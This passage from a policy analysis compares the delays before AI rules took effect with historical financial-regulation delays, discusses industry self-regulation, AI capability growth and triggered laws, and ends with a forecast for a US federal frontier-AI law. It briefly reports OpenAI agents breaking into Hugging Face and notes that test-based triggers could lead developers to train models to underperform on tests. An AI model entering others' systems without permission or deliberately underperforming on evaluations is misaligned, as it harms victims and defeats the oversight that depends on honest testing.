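The analysis gives two medians for China's total lag, 10.2 months and 31 months, and attributes the second to a "collapsed" set of milestones. China's deep-synthesis rules applied 31 months after OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models applied 62.2 months after GPT-3 and 32.1 months after ChatGPT, which are the analysis's upper and lower bounds for the EU. The longer figures probably count successive language models as one technology that began with GPT-3, while the shorter ones count each model as a separate milestone.

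The 10.2-month median is the less reliable of the two Chinese figures, because one rule can be counted as several quick responses. China's generative AI measures took effect 8.5 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and 5 months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Regulators published their draft only four weeks after GPT-4's release, so they had almost certainly started work before GPT-4 came out. According to the analysis, lags for later models look shorter partly because the AI Act covered several of them at once.

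The United States and the United Kingdom have no median lag because most of their cases still had no binding rule when the analysis ended, on 31 December 2025. California's SB 53 applied from the next day, so the American lag for ChatGPT would have been 37 months if the analysis had run one day longer and counted state laws. No jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at AI for predicting protein structures, although such AI could help people design toxins.

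The analysis also concludes that AI rules arrived quickly by historical standards, since the United States took 23 years from the first powered flight to regulate aviation and 58 years from the telephone patent to create a telecommunications regulator. But it counts those lags from an invention, while it counts the AI lags from products that came decades after researchers had built the first neural networks. AI law would look slow if counted from those first networks. None of these lags are comparable with the financial delays, because they start from a new capability and the financial delays start from an incident.

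### The delays

The table gives delays to the nearest month. It leaves out Italy's order, which enforced an existing rule, and the White House Accord, which is voluntary. If a rule does not yet apply, the delay runs to the date it is due to take effect. For the missing federal law, the delay runs to 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Adopted | First applied | From ChatGPT | From a closer incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
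| China, generative AI | 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 8 | None |
| EU, general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 32 | None |
| California, frontier developers | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 37 | None |
| California, companion chatbots | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 37 | 14 (Character.AI lawsuit) |
| EU, nudification ban | 8 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 48 | 11 (Grok) |
| New York, frontier developers | December 2025 | due 1 January 2027 | 49 | None |
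| EU, listed high-risk uses | 13 June 2024 | due 2 December 2027 | 60 | None |
| US federal, frontier developers | None | None | over 48 | 4 to 5 (Hugging Face) |

Only the ban and the chatbot law followed a specific public harm, and each began to apply within 14 months of that harm. Legislators wrote the other rules before anything like the Hugging Face break-in had happened. New York's act will apply about six months after the break-in, but the governor signed it seven months before, so it should not count as a response.

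## Whether the financial delays are a guide to general-purpose AI

The EU's nudification ban and California's chatbot law are too few cases to give a base rate for how quickly governments respond to AI incidents, so forecasters have to borrow cases from another field. The thirteen financial cases help only if the factors that slowed or sped up those rules also affect AI rules. Some do, but AI also differs from finance in ways that could make the delays longer or shorter.

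### The same institutions

The main reason to expect similar delays is that many of the same institutions will make the rules. A federal AI law has to pass the Senate, which refused to take up the Clarity Act in September 2026, and AI bills have stalled at an earlier stage. Eleven cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of these bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

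Congress has argued for years over how to divide power over crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. The comparable argument about AI is whether a federal law should replace state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise that a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed eleven months later. A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

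AI rules would face the same courts too, but those courts have become harder on agencies since the SEC wrote its flash crash rules. According to *Governing AI Without Agencies*, recent Supreme Court decisions let companies challenge an old rule when it first harms them, and judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A US agency that wrote AI rules today would therefore face more legal risk than the SEC did in 2010, so the financial delays may understate how long it would take.

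Swap dealers lobbied against regulation in the 1990s, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June 2026. Industry support does not guarantee a law, however, since large crypto companies also want a federal law and still don't have one. Companies often support a law because they expect the alternative to be worse for them. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that technology companies prefer a single federal law to many state laws and court cases because it lowers their legal risk. An AI developer can want such a law and still oppose most of what a safety group would put in it.

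### A narrow fix, then a general law

Financial regulators often dealt with one part of a problem quickly and took years over the rest. AI rules have followed the same pattern. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and the EU banned nudification apps within a year of the Grok scandal, but the EU's duties for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

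The tendency for narrow rules to come before a general law is real but not very informative. Narrow rules are easier to write in any field, so the same order would probably appear in food safety or aviation. It helps a forecaster guess what will come first, but gives little idea of when the general law will follow. A more useful lesson from financial history is that an early fix can remove the pressure for further action. The securities firms' voluntary framework of 1995 did that for derivatives, and the White House Accord could do it for AI.

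### Why AI could take longer

Most of the quick financial rules came from agencies that already had the power to make them. No US agency licenses AI developers or has a legal right to inspect their models. The EU is better placed, since its AI Office can now enforce the AI Act against developers.

The US government used one of its blunt powers in the summer of 2026. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). So the government can stop a model faster than the SEC introduced trading pauses. But export-control powers give companies no standard to meet, and officials who can impose restrictions informally can also lift them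 informally.

AI also has no equivalent of the exchanges, whose rules bind their members. The closest attempt so far came on 1 December 2026, when the Long-Term Stock Exchange announced that it had asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards. Companies would have to get their AI risk policies independently examined every year and report on them publicly, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would presumably bind only companies listed on that exchange, and a company that disliked them could list elsewhere. By contrast, the 2010 trading pauses worked because every exchange adopted them at once.

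Harm from AI is often harder to attribute and price than financial harm. After the flash crash, anyone could see which trades had taken place at a cent, and P&G could state its loss to the nearest million dollars. If a teenager who talked to a chatbot every day dies by suicide, a court may need years to decide how much the chatbot contributed. Some AI incidents are clearer, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which had a known victim and attacker. Regulators can sometimes act without knowing the cause, as the trading pauses showed, but those pauses could rely on share prices, which are public and undisputed. Regulators have no comparable number for judging when an AI model has become dangerous.

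The last reason to expect a longer delay is rivalry between countries. Officials who fear that strict rules will help China may prefer to wait. Financial officials had the same worry. Alan Greenspan warned in 1998 that swaps trading would move to London, and governments overcame this fear only after a crisis had hurt them all. However, China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, so rivalry has not stopped it from regulating. A government can also apply its rules to foreign products. Thomas suggests that the United States could forbid cloud companies from hosting a foreign model until it passes American tests. That would cover most business use, but a determined individual could still reach the model.

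### Why AI could be quicker

Several AI rules arrived before any disaster. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models and California's law both applied before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was rare in finance, although the SEC had proposed its Market Access Rule before the flash crash. But the early AI rules are modest. California's law mostly requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Light rules are easier to pass early than strict ones, so these dates do not show that a strict rule would also come early.

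There are also few leading developers. Only a handful of models on the market in July 2026 had used the 10²⁶ calculations that trigger California's law, according to Thomas, and six companies signed the Accord. A small group can agree on a rule quickly or resist it, depending mostly on whether the rule suits its members. The exchanges wrote the trading pauses within weeks in 2010 but took ten years to start the audit trail. GAO told Congress in 1994 that much of the US derivatives market depended on 15 dealers, and almost 19 years passed before any of them had to clear a swap.

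The public cares more about AI than it did about swaps. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that 80 per cent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Public support may not be enough to produce a law, since most people also wanted crypto exchanges to stop losing their customers' money. Congress has moved fastest when a crisis threatened voters' savings or cost public money, as in 2008. If AI causes a disaster on that scale, high public attention should make a law more likely. Without one, AI has to compete for attention with voters' other concerns.

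A US federal law seems more likely to take longer than the financial rules did, because it would have to create powers that financial agencies already had. In the EU, a shorter delay seems at least as likely as a longer one, because the law and the regulator already exist.

### Should the industry write its own rules?

Exchanges wrote the quickest rule in the financial record, which makes a similar body for AI attractive. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA on 14 July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration was considering something similar that month.

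Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues against relying on such a body. He accepts that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" (quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026), but worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense (Steele, 2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*).

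Thomas takes the opposite view of how large that part should be. He would make every frontier developer join a self-regulatory organisation, whose staff would draft the rules and audit the companies. A federal agency would have to approve each rule. The organisation's board would have two or three more independent members than industry members. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the organisation, so no single developer could threaten its budget.

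Thomas mainly argues that the organisation could act faster than an agency. It could pay experienced AI engineers, who cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay, and it would not have to follow notice-and-comment rulemaking itself. Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedoms, but Thomas notes that it never has. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking, although the same outlet had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

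Thomas recognizes that an industry body may write one easy set of rules and stop, so he would let the supervising agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. In the case of the audit trail, more than four years passed between the SEC's order for a plan and its approval of one. With Thomas's power, the SEC could have imposed its own plan, although it would still have needed the staff to design one.

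The two writers' positions are closer than they seem, because Thomas also wants a statute, compulsory membership and a government supervisor with a veto. American self-regulation has moved toward government control too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took over decisions that stock exchanges and brokers' associations had once made. Private bodies still do much of the daily work, but the agency increasingly determines the rules.

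They differ most over what to do before Congress acts. Thomas thinks the president could immediately sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which lets companies cooperate on national security without breaking competition law. Companies that joined early would help set norms that would probably last. Steele's warning applies to this stage, when the largest companies would be writing the norms and nobody could overrule them. Interim arrangements can also last a long time, as the SEC's voluntary principles for exchange computers did.

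The Accord is an arrangement of this kind. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord needs the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight.

The financial cases support Thomas on speed once a supervisor exists, and Steele on what happens without one. They also suggest that creating a supervised body takes time. The electricity industry, which Thomas cites as a model, had voluntary reliability standards for decades. After the blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress passed a law to make the standards compulsory. They became binding in June 2007, 46 months after the blackout.

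### The same delay costs more

A four-year delay matters more for a technology that changes every few months than for one that barely changes in four years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. Breeden cited METR's estimate that this length was doubling about every four months in 2024.

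If the length of task a model can do doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) over a delay of d months. The table applies this to three financial delays, all measured from the flash crash to the day regulators or legislators adopted the rule. It starts with a model that can do a one-hour task.

| Delay | Doublings, at one every 4 months | Growth | The one-hour task becomes | Growth, at one doubling every 7 months |
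|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses, 35 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 73 minutes | 1.1 times |
| Price bands, 25 months | about 6 | 76 times | about two working weeks | 12 times |
| MiFID II, 4 years | 12 | 4,096 times | about two working years | 116 times |

Regulators who acted 35 days after an incident would be writing a rule for nearly the same technology that caused it, but after four years they would be regulating systems that could do two years of a person's work without help, and the rule might address problems that no longer mattered much.

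Financial markets also changed while regulators worked, but far more slowly than AI. The notional value of over-the-counter derivatives grew about sevenfold between the end of 2000 and June 2008. If AI task lengths doubled every four months, they would grow as much in 11 months. Even moderate growth can undermine a rule. The number of options quotes doubled roughly every 20 months between 2017 and 2025, which helped to drive up the audit trail's costs.

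These calculations assume that the trend continues, which nobody can promise. Over ten years, the median delay of the main financial rules, the trend would produce 30 doublings, or an increase by a factor of about a billion. That figure has no sensible meaning, so the calculation fails well before ten years.

The trend itself is also uncertain. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the estimate for one recent model was 2.3 times the central figure. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. By June 2026, Breeden thought recent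 advances in cyber capabilities pointed to faster growth.

Task length also does not measure harm. A model that can do a task 76 times as long is not 76 times as dangerous, and better models may help defenders as much as attackers. The calculation supports a narrower claim, that a rule aimed at a particular product or ability will go out of date during a normal delay in financial regulation. This holds even on the slower seven-month trend, which would still lengthen the tasks a model can do more than a hundredfold in four years.

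### The case for waiting

Fast change can also be a reason to wait. Rinehart borrows the idea of a real option from finance, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A company that can build a factory now or next year benefits from keeping the choice open because it will know more about demand next year. Regulators who delay a rule keep a similar choice. Rinehart adds that they can still act in the meantime because consumer protection law, product recalls and discrimination law already apply to AI.

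An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose a rule would cost companies and their customers $10 billion, which they could not recover later. There is a 40 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case applying the rule from the start would prevent $30 billion of harm. The expected net benefit of acting now is 0.4 × $30 billion − $10 billion, or $2 billion.

If legislators wait two years, they will know whether the technology is dangerous, and they can avoid the cost if it is safe. Suppose the harm in those two years would be $5 billion. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × (30 − 5 − 10), or $6 billion, three times as much as acting now. If the harm in those years would be $20 billion, waiting is worth nothing. Waiting and acting now are worth the same when the early harm is $15 billion, half of the total. A faster technology probably does more of its harm during the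 wait, so the case for waiting weakens as the doubling time shortens.

The example also assumes that legislators act as soon as they learn of the danger. The option to regulate later is worth little if no one can use it in time. Only one of the thirteen main financial rules applied within two years of its incident, and between 2000 and 2010 US law stopped regulators from using this option on swaps at all. If legislators had a 30 per cent chance of acting in time, waiting would be worth only $1.8 billion, even with the lower early harm. Advocates of waiting rarely account for the chance that legislators act too late, and this omission seems to be the weakest part of their case.

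Roberta Romano, by contrast, worries about hasty laws. A Congress that legislates under the pressure of a crisis may not yet understand what went wrong, and the laws it passes are hard to repeal, so Romano has argued that they should expire unless Congress renews them. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, sees the same danger in AI. After the EU added its chapter on general-purpose models, developers began to improve models by letting them use more computing power on each answer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't capture well. Leicht also thinks SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would soon have done a poor job of identifying the leading models.

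Early action need not be hasty, however. A legislature that acts only after a disaster is most likely to legislate in a hurry, so waiting for clear evidence of harm can produce the kind of law Romano fears. Trial rules with an end date, like the trading pauses, are another possible answer to the problem.

Some rules also make waiting more useful. If developers have to report incidents and let auditors examine their models, legislators learn whether they need to do more. Leicht, who opposes comprehensive AI law for now, supports transparency rules and outside evaluations partly for this reason. Rinehart wrote in February 2025 that detection matters more than prevention for existential risk, and a duty to report incidents is one way to detect problems. There is therefore a much stronger case for delaying strict rules on how to build models than for delaying a duty to report incidents.

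### Laws that switch on later

Legislators could also pass a law now that applies only if a specified event occurs. The law professor Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes rules that become stricter as models become more powerful, with an outright ban on some uses beyond a certain point. AI companies have similarly promised to have particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a dangerous ability. Skladany thinks these promises fall short because they do not cover every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough. Zhang (2025), in *From innovation delta to regulatory singularity*, suggests that financial rules could adjust automatically within set limits when the data cross a threshold, much as some central banks respond to inflation.

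In the invented example, a perfect trigger is better than acting now or waiting, because people pay for the rule only if the danger is real, and the rule applies before the harm begins. A trigger that misses the danger half the time is worth half as much.

| Choice | Value if early harm is $5 billion | Value if early harm is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Wait two years, then act if necessary | $6 billion | $0 |
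| Pass a law with a perfect trigger | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Pass a law with a trigger that works half the time | $4 billion | $4 billion |

An unreliable trigger is therefore worse than waiting if harm comes slowly, but better than both alternatives if it comes quickly. The example leaves out false alarms, which would make triggers less attractive.

Leicht objects that nobody can measure AI abilities well enough. A vague condition, such as an expert panel's judgement, leaves companies unsure what the law requires, while a precise one, such as a test score, gives them a reason to train a model to do badly on that test. Leicht also objects that voters give little credit for a law that does nothing on the day it passes.

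Finance offers some evidence on both. Market-wide trading halts worked in March 2020 because they are triggered by falls in the S&P 500, which everyone can see. The EU's limit on large foreign-currency stablecoins depends on the number and value of payments, which an issuer can count. These triggers use numbers that someone records anyway and that a firm would struggle to fake. A model's ability to help build a weapon is not such a number, which supports Leicht's first objection. A legislator could use something easier to observe, such as a confirmed case in which a model entered another organisation's computers without permission, but that trigger would fire only after the first harm.

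The political objection looks weaker. EU legislators put the stablecoin limit inside a much larger law and could take credit for the rest of it. Legislators could do the same with an AI bill by combining a duty to report incidents, which would apply at once, with stricter duties that take effect only once a trigger is met.

### One forecast in full

The financial cases can produce a forecast if the question is precise enough. One such question is whether a US federal law will impose safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, with at least one duty in force by 31 December 2028.

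The answer is yes if Congress passes a statute after 5 December 2026 that requires developers of models above some threshold of size, cost or ability to test them for severe risks, report serious incidents to a government body or submit to outside audits. At least one of these duties must be in force, with a legal penalty, on 31 December 2028. Executive orders, voluntary promises, conditions in government contracts, export controls and bans on particular kinds of content do not count. Nor does a law that is suspended by a court order on that day. The statute's text and court records settle any dispute.

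The count starts with the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, about 29 months before the deadline. In two of the thirteen financial cases (15 per cent), a first binding rule applied within 29 months, but in both an agency already had the power to make the rule. In the seven cases that needed legislation, the fastest rule took 36 months.

An event that occurred in none of seven past cases can still occur. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (0 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 11 per cent (odds of 1 to 8). Almost five months have passed without a federal law, but this does not change the base rate, because none of the seven financial delays had ended by that point either.

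Congress has a head start, which raises the odds. Members wrote bills before the break-in or soon after it, and *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says one of them could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Developers want a national law that replaces state laws, so supporters of safety rules have something to trade. Legislators in California and the EU have also responded to narrower AI harms within 14 months. For these reasons, the central estimate multiplies the odds by 2.5.

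The central estimate multiplies the odds by 0.6 to account for politics. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers while a Republican president keeps the veto. The White House has proposed a framework with no new regulator, and Democrats are likely to ask for more than that. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House bill that would make it easier to sue developers. It also describes a catastrophic-risk plan from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair. Compromise is still possible, since the House draft on state laws had sponsors from both parties.

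The central estimate includes a 25 per cent chance that an AI disaster threatens the public on the scale of the 2008 crisis, and does so in time to affect the result. If that happens, the odds are multiplied by 3.9, the increase Romano found for banking laws during and soon after crises. This multiplier may be too high because it comes from a different field and measures whether Congress passed a law, not whether the law applied by a deadline.

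| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, as odds | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Head start in Congress | × 1.5 | × 2.5 | × 4 |
| Divided government and the dispute over state laws | × 0.4 | × 0.6 | × 0.8 |
| Probability without a disaster | 7% | 16% | 29% |
| Probability after a disaster (odds × 3.9) | 23% | 42% | 61% |
| Chance of a disaster in time | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Final probability | 9% | 22% | 42% |

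The central forecast is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 42, or about 22 per cent, with a plausible range from 9 to 42 per cent. The base rate comes from counting cases, but the multipliers are judgements, and another careful forecaster could choose different ones. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much difference the head start makes or how likely a disaster is.

The AI rules in force so far provide a rough check on the financial base rate. Neither the EU's chapter on general-purpose models nor California's law took effect within 29 months of ChatGPT's release, and no federal law did either. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT's release was not an incident, but it gives no reason to think that the base rate is far too low.

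Some people in the industry hoped for much faster action. According to Thomas, Hassabis told the news site Axios in July that he wanted the new standards body to be working before the end of 2026. The deadlines the White House announced on 3 December do not include one for that body.

The probability should rise well above 22 per cent if either chamber of Congress passes a qualifying bill in 2027. It should fall sharply if neither has done so by the end of that year, because a law also needs time to take effect. California's law applied three months after the governor signed it, but the GENIUS Act will have taken 18 months to take effect.
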